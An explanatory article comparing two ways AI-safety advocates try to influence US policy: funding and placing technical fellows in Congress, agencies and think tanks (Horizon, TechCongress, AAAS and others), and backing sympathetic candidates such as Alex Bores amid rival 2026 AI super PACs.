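# Placing staff or backing candidates: two ways to bring AI-safety expertise into the US government

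## How AI expertise reaches the US government

Elected politicians and the much larger number of people who work for them make AI policy in the United States. The AI-safety community, a loose network of researchers, nonprofits and donors who think advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, has tried to reach both groups. It trains specialists and places them as staff in Congress, the federal agencies and the White House. It also backs the election campaigns of candidates who already favour AI-safety rules. Donors to these campaigns hope for champions, meaning elected politicians who make AI safety a priority and put political effort into it, whereas ordinary supporters would only vote for it.

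The policies these people want depend on which danger worries them most. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit that encourages its readers to take such jobs, lists safety evaluations before companies deploy powerful systems, liability for firms whose systems cause serious harm, security conditions on access to the most advanced chips, and international agreements on safety standards. Some of these measures need an act of Congress, but an agency or the president could take others immediately under existing powers.

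### Members' offices and committees

Every member of Congress runs a separate office and hires its staff, called personal office staff. A chief of staff manages the office, a legislative director supervises its policy work, and a handful of legislative assistants divide the issues among themselves. Junior aides answer letters and phone calls, while caseworkers in the district or state help constituents who have trouble with a federal agency. In the House, one legislative assistant may cover AI along with energy, banking and foreign affairs. That assistant suggests bills, recommends how the member should vote, and writes the member's questions and statements for hearings.

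Most of the detailed work on a bill happens in committee. Committee staff draft the text in their field, negotiate over it, organise hearings and question agencies about how they carry out the law. They are usually more experienced than the aides in members' offices, cover fewer issues and don't handle constituent mail. The chair, who comes from the majority party, controls one set of these jobs, and the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority, controls the other. An aide therefore has more influence when their party holds the majority in that chamber. Authorising committees write the laws that set an agency's tasks and powers, while the appropriations committees decide how much money it gets. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* rates legislative posts on committees and in party leaders' offices as the best places in Congress to have an effect. Most people reach these posts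 after working in a member's office or building expertise elsewhere.

There are few of these posts. The Congressional Research Service counts staff from the chambers' telephone directories, since no official head count by office appears to exist. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) reports 9,247 House staff in 2023, including 6,680 in members' offices and 1,170 on committees. The average member had about 15 aides, eight in Washington and the rest in the district. The law allows each member up to 18 permanent aides, plus four part-time or temporary ones. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) reports 6,019 Senate staff in 2022, including 4,162 in senators' offices and 1,194 on committees. Together, the two chambers have roughly 2,400 committee staff to cover every subject on which Congress legislates. The Senate Commerce Committee, which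 handles much of the technology legislation, had 71, including both parties' staff and the clerks as well as the people who write bills.

House committee staff also fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 a year later, after a new majority took over, and has never recovered. Staffing in members' own offices stayed about the same over these decades. Petersen observes that this may reflect a shift from collective work on legislation and oversight towards each member's own constituents and politics. Committees now have fewer specialists of their own to consult and fewer positions to offer outside technical experts.

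House members set their aides' titles, duties and pay, as the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2021* explains, so a job title is only a rough guide to what an aide does or earns. Salaries are generally lower than in the executive branch and private firms, which matters a good deal when recruiting machine-learning engineers. Staff also leave quickly. In a 2013 survey reported by the political-science site Good Authority, nearly half of congressional staff, and 63 percent of those based in Washington, were looking for another job within the year. The survey is old and measured intentions rather than departures. Aides in a member's office also have little job security, because they keep their jobs only as long as the member holds the seat and wants them there.

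### Agencies and the White House

Most federal employees work in departments and agencies, which turn laws and presidential orders into rules, tests, contracts and prosecutions. Several already handle AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips companies may export and to whom. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in Commerce, evaluates what American and foreign models can do. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that deceive consumers about AI products. An official in one of these bodies covers fewer issues than a congressional aide but is much more directly involved in enforceable decisions.

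The great majority of agency staff are career civil servants, who compete for their posts and stay when the presidency changes hands. Political appointees fill the top posts and leave with the president who chose them, if not before. Career hiring is slow and opaque. Applicants may wait months for a reply, and posts involving defence or intelligence also need a security clearance, which can take more than a year. 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships partly because they let people avoid many of these hurdles.

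The Executive Office of the President, commonly called the White House, has about 2,000 staff in more than 20 offices. Only about a tenth are political appointees, by the same guide's estimate. White House staff have few legal powers of their own. They draft executive orders, prepare the president's budget request and settle disputes among agencies. They can do some of this within days, while Congress would need months or years. They have to advance the administration's policy even if they disagree with it, so an AI specialist who joins mainly influences how a president pursues an aim and has much less influence over whether to pursue it.

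### Who may pay a fellow in Congress

A policy fellow is a specialist who works in a government office or think tank for a fixed term, usually one or two years, and is often paid by an outside organization. Congress allows this arrangement even though both chambers forbid "unofficial office accounts", meaning private support for official work. When the House adopted its ban in 1977, the commission that proposed it said that neither private companies nor anyone else should pay for the House's official business. A House ethics panel soon extended the ban to free services because it saw no logical difference between giving services and giving money.

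The same panel made an exception for educational programmes, which permits congressional fellowships. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), an office may accept a fellow paid by someone else if the programme mainly benefits the fellow's education and gives no undue advantage to special interests. An organisation with no ties to a congressional office should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices, as the committee had already told all members in a 1990 letter. The fellow must follow the House code of conduct and may not carry a House business card.

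The most restrictive condition is that a House fellow should have no duties that bring the sponsor any direct or indirect benefit, apart from the fellow's own learning. In the manual's example, a scientist spends a year with the Science Committee while a pharmaceutical company keeps paying her salary. The committee may take her as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

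Senate rules are similar. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) defines a fellow as either a private-sector employee or the holder of an award from an outside sponsor such as a foundation, so a fellow does not need a regular employer. The supervising senator must judge whether the arrangement is mainly educational. The committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars a fellow whose money comes primarily from one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. Elsewhere, the same guidance states the rule more broadly, applying it to any "outside entity".

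Neither committee's guidance on fellows separates a sponsor's financial interest from its policy aims, so it is unclear how the guidance applies to AI safety. A drug company has an obvious interest in a drug bill. A nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks earns nothing from a bill on safety testing, but the bill would advance the purpose its donors support. A strict reading would bar an AI-safety group from paying a fellow to work on AI-safety bills, while a looser one would count only material gain or special access as an interest. Programmes that place technologists in Congress, such as TechCongress and Horizon, have to operate with this uncertainty, and a careful office would ask its ethics committee before assigning a fellow to such bills.

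Disclosure rules for staff paid by outside organizations differ sharply between the chambers. Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires the supervisor of anyone who serves more than four weeks on outside pay to report who pays and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. A fellow who works full time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The House required no such reports when Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, testified to a House committee during the pandemic. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton also found that about 14 percent of 442 Senate reports from April 2016 to July 2018 left out the source of the fellow's pay. He described a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories, a privately managed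 government nuclear-weapons laboratory, who helped the Senate energy committee with a bill that touched on the national laboratories' work while Sandia paid the fellow's salary. Stretton wanted to keep fellowships, but with the House copying the Senate's forms and both chambers enforcing their own rules.

### Assignments to agencies

Press accounts sometimes attribute congressional fellowships to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, or IPA. The statute does not bear this out. It lets a university, a nonprofit or another eligible body lend an employee to a federal agency, and the definition of "Federal agency" in the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* covers executive agencies, the courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not name the offices of members or the committees of either chamber. The government's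 personnel office may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but that phrase fits an institution like the Library better than a senator's staff. A fellow in Congress normally serves under the ethics rules, and a specialist on loan to the Commerce Department may serve under the IPA. (Agencies can also lend their own employees to a House committee for up to a year. No comparable law lets them lend staff to a member's personal office.)

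A think tank can lend an employee to a federal agency only if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency checks this from the think tank's articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of nonprofit status. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) also requires the employee to have already spent at least 90 days in a career position with the think tank, so a donor cannot set up a nonprofit to hire an expert and place them in an agency immediately. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency may extend it by two more. After four continuous years, the employee must return to the think tank for at least twelve months before another assignment. Either side can end the arrangement at any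 time.

| Post | Who chooses the person | Who pays | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide in a member's office | The member | Congress | While the member wishes and holds the seat |
| Committee aide | Usually the chair or ranking member | Congress | While that leader wishes; a change of party control often ends it |
| Career civil servant | The agency, usually by open competition | The agency | No fixed end |
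| Political appointee | The president or senior appointees | The agency | Usually no longer than the administration |
| Fellow in Congress | The host office | Often an outside sponsor | A fixed term, usually one or two years |
| IPA assignee | The agency, with the lender's agreement | Agency, lender or both, by agreement | Up to two years, plus up to two more |

### Money in elections

Federal law limits what a person may give a candidate to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle. The primary and the general election count separately, so one donor can give $7,000 to a candidate who competes in both. A hundred donors who each give the maximum for a primary supply $350,000, which the campaign can spend on staff, travel or advertising. The Federal Election Commission publishes the names of donors who give a candidate more than $200. This is a drawback for donors who also hope to work in government,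 and 80,000 Hours warns that donations can tie a person to one party and close off later jobs.

Larger sums go through super PACs, political committees that may raise unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions. They may spend without limit and explicitly urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate, but they may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They must disclose their donors, though a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own funders private. Super PACs also pay more than candidates for some advertising, because broadcasters must offer candidates, but not super PACs, their lowest rates in the weeks before an election. Backers of the AI industry and advocates of AI-safety rules both formed super PACs for the 2026 elections. Charities may pay for a fellowship but may not support or oppose a candidate.

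In most House districts, one party's nominee is almost certain to win in November, so voters in that party's primary effectively choose the representative. Fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, and they can't choose by party label, as most general-election voters do. Most states also let a candidate win a primary without a majority, so a third of the vote or less may be enough in a crowded field. In California and Washington, however, the top two primary candidates advance to November regardless of party, so two Democrats or two Republicans may face each other again. The winner of a safe seat has little to fear from the other party and may stay in office for decades.

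How much another dollar or another career achieves by each route depends on marginal cost and counterfactual effect. Marginal cost is the price of one more unit of a result, such as one more percentage point in a candidate's chance of winning. Counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise. For example, a fellowship may go to someone who would have found a government job without it, and a donation may go to a candidate who was going to win anyway.

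## The case for placing and training staff

People who favour the staff route begin with a shortage of technical knowledge in government. Fewer than 1 percent of new AI doctoral graduates go into public service, according to *Tech Ethics & Policy*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Travis Moore worked for a House Democrat for six years and later founded the TechCongress fellowship. He told Roll Call that as an aide he was "increasingly underwater" as technology issues came up, and that he struggled to find experts to ask. He concluded that Congress needs this expertise on its own staff. Remco Zwetsloot co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the best-known AI-policy fellowship. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he argues that the public cannot rely on companies alone to govern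 important technologies, and that government struggles to do its part because it lacks talent and independent expertise.

Some politicians agree about the shortage. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Cruz is a Republican who favours light regulation, so a congressional office may want technical help without wanting AI-safety rules.

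Offices also get this help without paying a salary. Evie Freeman, counsel to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, told Stanford HAI that her committee wants people with hands-on technical expertise involved and makes full use of its fellows. Zwetsloot says that a single round of the Horizon Fellowship showed real demand among host organisations.

Staff placements also depend less on election results. A donor who backs a losing candidate usually gains little, but a specialist can work for whoever wins. The next TechCongress class starts in January 2027, two months after the midterm elections, and its fellows will choose among members who already hold their seats. An aide whose boss later loses keeps the skills and contacts and can look for a job in another office, on a committee or at an agency.

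A fellowship programme can work with both parties. TechCongress (2026) places equal numbers of fellows in Democratic and Republican offices. Of the five fellows who became permanent congressional staff in 2025, one joined Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, to cover AI and export controls, and another joined Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. Working with both parties matters most on committees, where control can change at the next election. Individual aides have less freedom to do this, since they usually have to build a career in one party.

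Zwetsloot does not think fellowships can solve the shortage by themselves, because they are too small and government needs the expertise permanently. He treats the fellowship year as a way into government. Someone who joins a member's office at 28 may be running a committee's staff at 40, though the sponsor paid for only the first year or two.

A technically trained aide will not necessarily support AI-safety rules. Horizon takes no policy positions and, by Zwetsloot's account, turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. TechCongress avoids applicants with narrow policy agendas, according to its *About Us*. Founders Pledge expects better scientific literacy to protect against both too much regulation and too little. Donors who want mandatory safety testing are therefore betting that people who understand advanced AI will tend to take its dangers seriously,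 or will at least write more workable rules. If they back a candidate instead, they can ask about the candidate's position on safety testing before they donate.

### The Horizon Fellowship

Zwetsloot had the idea while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. He met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky hires. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, agreed to incubate a fellowship that would prepare technical people for policy jobs, and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit. Some AI experts say the grant-maker's network focuses too much on long-term risks and too little on current harms. Zwetsloot replies that he ran the project independently from the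 start, and that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda.

According to the call for the 2027 class, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. They need to know their technical field but do not need policy experience or a particular degree. Each applies to work in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank, though junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD, can only go to think tanks.

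Accepted applicants train remotely and part-time for ten weeks between January and March, so they can keep their jobs or finish a degree. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them practise for interviews. Most receive several offers. Once a fellow starts, usually in the summer, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs all the work. Junior fellows serve six months and the rest serve twelve, and all may get a second term.

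Pay for 2027 is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow, who will typically have 12 or more years of experience. Each also gets $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon had to avoid paying so much that it attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The new senior grade will test that policy, because congressional salaries are low and a senior fellow who joins an office's own payroll may take a steep pay cut.

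The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026 and was preparing 35 more, its largest class so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). It also runs a Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme that offers people seeking AI-policy work mentoring, application help and grants of up to $100,000. The first two groups had more than 60 participants and about $400,000 in grants. Horizon planned to expand this to at least 100 people and $1 million a year.

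Horizon spent $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings. These totals cover all of Horizon's work, including workshops and career advice, so dividing them by the number of fellows would overstate the cost of a fellowship. Grantable also lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest funder was Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, with $11.8 million. More than half of the total came through National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. These organizations manage giving accounts for other people, so the filings do not show whose money it was.

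Founders Pledge calls Horizon's work highly scalable and says that extra funding can increase its impact. But Horizon's filings show that it held $20 million in assets at the end of 2024, nearly four times what it had spent that year, and in an early 2026 job advertisement it described staff capacity as the biggest obstacle to a larger fellowship. More money can pay for more staff, but recruiting and training them takes time, so a new donation may not produce another fellow for a year or two.

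### Other placement programmes

TechCongress is older than Horizon and works only with Congress. Moore modelled it on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. By its own count, TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people since 2015. Its classes are small. It had 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped for 20 in 2026 (TechCongress, 2025), but 16 began in January 2026.

TechCongress applicants write two essays and a technology-policy memo. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* explains that reviewers first read applications without names, then hold interviews of 20 and 45 minutes and check references. Fellows spend three weeks in Washington learning about legislative procedure, committee jurisdictions, memos and investigations, and then interview with offices. The early-career track, for people with two to six years of experience, runs from January to October.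 The mid-career track requires at least eight years of experience and runs from January to December. Mid-career fellows in the 2027 class will receive $100,600 a year, according to a notice to applicants from America's Future (2026). Early-career fellows will receive the equivalent of $78,000 a year, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

TechCongress takes no money from companies and lets no single funder supply more than a quarter of its budget. Some funding ties exist between the programmes. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation of filings, shows that Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs the largest of these fellowships.

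AAAS's fellowship program began with seven fellows on Capitol Hill in 1973. It now places more than 250 a year across all three branches of the federal government and has over 4,000 alumni, according to STPF Alumni's *Who We Are*. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) describes the fellows as scientists with doctorates and highly experienced engineers with master's degrees, chosen for one-year placements. Most of this work is unrelated to AI, but AAAS added a group for AI in the legislative branch for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025).

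Stanford HAI's programme is much shorter. It places graduate students with technical training in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank for ten weeks in the summer, and its second class had 12 students. One of them helped revise a Senate bill on how the government buys and uses AI. Afterwards she planned to keep building her technical expertise, with policy as a longer-term goal, while another student wanted to pursue healthcare start-ups. A summer placement lets students try policy work before they commit to it, and Stanford loses touch with fewer of its engineers than it would if they moved to Washington for good. The drawback for the host is that fellows leave at about the time they have learned the job.

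### Courses for people already on staff

Two other programmes are also called fellowships, but they teach people who already work in Congress and who keep their jobs and salaries throughout. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, ran its second AI course for congressional staff in the summer of 2026. Participants met near the Capitol on six Thursday evenings for two hours of drinks, presentations and off-the-record discussion. The topics included cybersecurity, energy, public health, and state, federal and international AI regulation.

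The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* offers to explore AI policy "through a market-oriented lens". Its themes include the benefits of competition and the pitfalls of picking winners and losers. An aide could finish the fellowship knowing far more about AI and feeling more sceptical of new safety rules. AI-safety groups could run a course from their own point of view, but groups with other views can do the same.

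Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy runs the *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*, a six-week pilot supported by the Hewlett and Packard foundations. It focuses on implementation, meaning how legislators can make sure agencies have the technology a new law depends on. It takes staff of both parties from members' offices and committees, at different levels of seniority.

Courses like these reach aides who already know the procedure, have their bosses' trust and may be drafting a bill that month. They cost little per person. But twelve hours of evening classes cannot give a legislative assistant the judgement of someone who has built or tested AI systems, and the assistant still has just as many other subjects to cover. A placed fellow gives the office an extra worker as well as the knowledge. Since aides leave quickly, a course has to be repeated every year or two to keep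 the same offices informed.

| Programme | Who takes part | Length | Recent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Specialists new to policy, in government or think tanks | 6 or 12 months, renewable | 35 in the 2026 class |
| TechCongress | Technologists, in Congress only | About 10 or 12 months | 16 began in January 2026 |
| AAAS | Scientists and engineers from all fields | One year | More than 250 a year |
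| Stanford HAI | Stanford graduate students | Ten weeks | 12 in the second class |
| R Street | Existing congressional staff | Six evenings | Not stated |
| Georgetown | Existing congressional staff | Six weeks | Not stated |

### What happens to the fellows

Horizon says in its call for applicants that over 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge reported that 100 percent stayed in policy and public service, at a time when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows. Both categories include think tanks, so neither figure shows how many former fellows work for the government.

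TechCongress estimates that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks and other civil-society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy than before. Different definitions may explain much of why this record looks worse than Horizon's. TechCongress reports government jobs separately, and Horizon might count some of the industry jobs as policy work.

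TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) gives a more informative number. Of the 130 fellows placed by the end of 2025, 35 had become full-time congressional staff, a little over a quarter. In the 2025 class, five of 14 did. Offices get a fellow's work for a year without paying a salary, but to hire one they have to use limited funds that they could have spent on someone else. The 35 hires are therefore good evidence that congressional offices found these people useful.

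The placement rates are weaker evidence. Horizon reports that nearly 100 percent of its fellows find a host, and TechCongress that none of its fellows has ever failed to. Both numbers start with people who have already passed a demanding selection, and the hosts pay no salary. (TechCongress made its claim when it had 95 fellows. It later counted 15 placements from the class of 16 that arrived in January 2026, without this necessarily meaning that anyone was turned away.)

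A deeper problem with retention rates is that the programmes choose people who already want these careers. Zwetsloot says that because Horizon wants its fellows to stay in public service, it has to select people willing to live on public-sector pay in the long run. TechCongress looks for leadership potential in technology policy and asks how the fellowship fits an applicant's career goals. This is a sensible way to choose fellows, but many of them might have found a policy job another way.

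Suppose 90 of a fellowship's 100 alumni work in policy five years later, a retention rate of 90 percent. The fellowship added 60 policy careers if 30 of those alumni would have worked in policy without it, but only ten if 80 would have. Even ten may overstate the change in government, because a former fellow who gets a committee job displaces another applicant. The committee gains the difference between the two, which could be large if the other applicant knew nothing about AI and small if they had similar training.

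Former participants report that the programmes changed their plans. One person quoted in La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) doubted that they would have moved into policy without a Horizon workshop, but this was a testimonial in an advertisement. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, all of whom said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. These interviews are better evidence, though grateful fellows may give a programme too much credit and can only guess what they would have done otherwise. Founders Pledge considered Horizon one of the best bets in its field but said it was too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence.

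A 2018 evaluation of TechCongress also relied mainly on fellows and their supervisors. The evaluator thought the programme's success was already clear from its placements, its reputation, the satisfaction of fellows and hosts, and the two fellows whom Senate offices had kept on. So the evaluator and Moore used the study to examine what makes staff work effective. The findings are useful for running a fellowship but don't show what the fellows would have done without one.

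A programme would learn much more by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, who should have similar ability and ambition, and checking where both groups were working two and five years later. If 85 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second were in policy, the fellowship would have raised the chance of working in policy by about 15 percentage points for applicants near the cut-off. A larger programme would admit more of these applicants, so the result would help a donor decide whether to fund more places. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison more reliable.

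Horizon or TechCongress would need to combine several years of data for a near-miss comparison, because only a few people in a class of 16 or 35 are close to the cut-off. Some rejected applicants would also win a different fellowship, so the study would measure what one programme adds to the rest and miss the effect of having such programmes at all. AAAS is better placed to do this because it has 250 fellows a year and, as its *We are making impact* mentions, separate semi-finalist and finalist stages that leave a record of who came close. Horizon and TechCongress do not give a near-miss comparison alongside their retention figures, and Founders Pledge's assessment does not include one either. It is unclear whether any of the programmes has done one.

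## The case for supporting sympathetic candidates

Only members of Congress, not their aides, can vote, introduce bills and trade their support on one measure for a colleague's support on another. An aide may draft an excellent AI-safety bill, but it will not advance if the member would rather spend the year on farm subsidies. People who favour backing candidates therefore look for politicians who already care enough about AI safety to fight for it, and try to get them elected.

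Eric Neyman, who advises donors worried about AI on political giving, made the fullest version of this argument in October 2025, on the day Alex Bores announced his run for a Manhattan seat in the House. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly with a master's degree in computer science, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Six months later, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman still thought that no other available donation would do as much for AI safety per dollar.

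### What a champion adds

Many members of Congress might vote for an AI-safety bill if it reached the floor, but getting it there takes time, favours and a willingness to annoy powerful opponents. Neyman's evidence that Bores would do this came from the RAISE Act in New York, where the leaders of the two chambers decide which bills get a vote. Technology companies were lobbying hard against the bill and implicitly threatening to spend money against legislators who helped it. By Neyman's account, Bores had built up enough goodwill with the leadership to get a vote anyway, and he chose to use that goodwill on AI safety. A legislator who merely agreed with the bill would probably have saved it for something else.

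Neyman thought Bores, if elected, might be the only member of Congress who made AI safety a priority and knew much about it. That was his impression rather than a count of members' records, and some members already work on parts of the problem. In Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, Bores named Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, as people he would approach to build a coalition. Adding another such member makes less difference the more these members already do.

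Neyman expected a champion to get money for AI safety into large spending bills and to add safety provisions to general AI legislation. A champion could also sponsor a major safety bill once Congress became more willing to pass one, perhaps under a new president in 2029. He reasoned that because the federal budget is about $7 trillion, a determined member could plausibly secure $1 billion of it. This is optimistic for a newcomer. Congress votes each year on only part of the budget, because programmes such as Social Security and Medicare largely run without annual approval, and the appropriations committees have most control over that part.

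A House seat can also lead to a more powerful job. Neyman guessed that Bores, if elected, would have about a 4 percent chance of becoming a senator and the same chance of reaching a cabinet-level post, such as commerce secretary. Because of these chances, Neyman did not judge the seat by its first two years alone.

Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that one fairly junior member is unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI rules in the next couple of years. Neyman argued, however, that the industry's attacks had made Bores so prominent that House Democrats would treat him as a leader and expert on AI in his first term. Bores would still need 218 votes to pass a bill in a full House. Transformer also notes that the RAISE Act lost much of its force, apparently at the request of technology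 investors, just before the governor signed it.

A champion may also disagree with some donors. One reader of Neyman's original case pointed out that Bores called himself pro-innovation and had praised New York's funding of AI research. He might therefore resist a ban on developing more advanced models, while an average Democrat might accept one if public opinion moved that way. Donors who want such a ban would need to ask a candidate about it before giving, because a politician with firm views on AI is harder to persuade than one with none.

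### Rare candidates and close primaries

Few politicians have written an AI-safety law and then run for Congress in a race they could win. Neyman expected opportunities this good only once every year or two. Another appeared almost immediately, when the press reported that Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote a well-known AI-safety bill, would also run for the House. But donors cannot create more such candidates by spending more, which is a reason to give heavily when a good one appears.

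Bores was running in a safe Democratic district, so the primary was the decisive contest. Neyman expected about 90,000 primary votes, split among several candidates, and thought the winner might beat the runner-up by fewer than a thousand. A slightly better-funded campaign could close such a gap, though it is hard to measure how many votes a given sum adds.

Money also matters before any voter sees an advertisement. Politicians and unions prefer not to waste an endorsement on someone who cannot win, and they want good relations with the winner. They take a campaign seriously when it raises a lot on its first day, and rivals may decide to stay out of the race. Neyman therefore urged people to give on the day Bores launched his campaign. Transformer reported in February 2026 that three quarters of Bores's donations came from outside New York, in large part from wealthy AI-safety advocates.

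The advantage shrinks as more money enters a race. Daniel Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the first money in a primary makes a candidate's name known, while later money must go toward persuading voters who already know the candidate. By April 2026, Neyman had lowered his estimate of how many votes another donation would win, because Bores had raised more than he expected and outside groups were spending heavily on the race.

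### From endorsements to large campaign funds

AI-safety advocates had tried electoral politics on a small scale before. In March 2024 Mark Beall, a co-author of a report on the dangers of advanced AI, launched what he believed was the first AI-safety super PAC. VentureBeat reported that the PAC planned a national campaign to educate voters about AI policy.

That autumn the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, asked candidates in notable races to fill in a questionnaire on AI safety. The group called this a small pilot project and endorsed two of the candidates who took part (Center for AI Policy, 2024). Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, had supported labels on AI-generated content and stronger cybersecurity standards. Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah, promised vigorous oversight of AI development. The endorsements came six days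 before the election, too late to do much to help either candidate raise money or recruit volunteers. Kean's proposals were also not closely related to the catastrophic risks that most concern Neyman.

The AI industry started on a much larger scale and copied a method from cryptocurrency companies. The crypto companies' super PAC, Fairshake, spent $10 million in 2024 to oppose Katie Porter, a House Democrat running for the Senate in California. She lost to Adam Schiff. Fairshake also helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025). Neyman believes Porter's defeat scared Congress away from opposing the crypto industry. The first federal crypto law did follow in 2025, but the 2024 elections also brought in a president who favoured crypto, so it is uncertain how much Fairshake contributed.

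In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits, with more than $100 million in commitments. Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide and Fairshake spokesman, runs it with Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. They then added another $25 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million between them, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity are smaller backers.

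Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. Pledges, or gifts to its nonprofit arm, may explain some of the difference.

Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI in place of separate state laws, and promises to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" along with the people who support them. The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* reports that its leaders say they want "sensible guardrails" rather than deregulation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that in May 2026 the group endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation. But a national framework could be strict or require very little. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years,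 before Congress had agreed on any general rules to replace the state laws.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson (D-Oklahoma) and Chris Stewart (R-Utah) founded Public First in late 2025 as a counterweight. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, announced a $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. According to the announcement, the group wants companies to disclose how they manage the risks of their most advanced models, and it supports export controls on AI chips and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

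| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Position on state AI laws | Replace them with a national framework | Keep them unless Congress passes stronger rules |

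Public First also helps candidates who are not champions. Its candidate questionnaire covers child safety, jobs and whistleblowers as well as national security, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The group's first advertisements supported two Republican senators: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for her work on children's online safety and a national AI framework, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, an advocate of export controls. This approach builds a wider coalition than Neyman's, but some members may have little interest in catastrophic risk.

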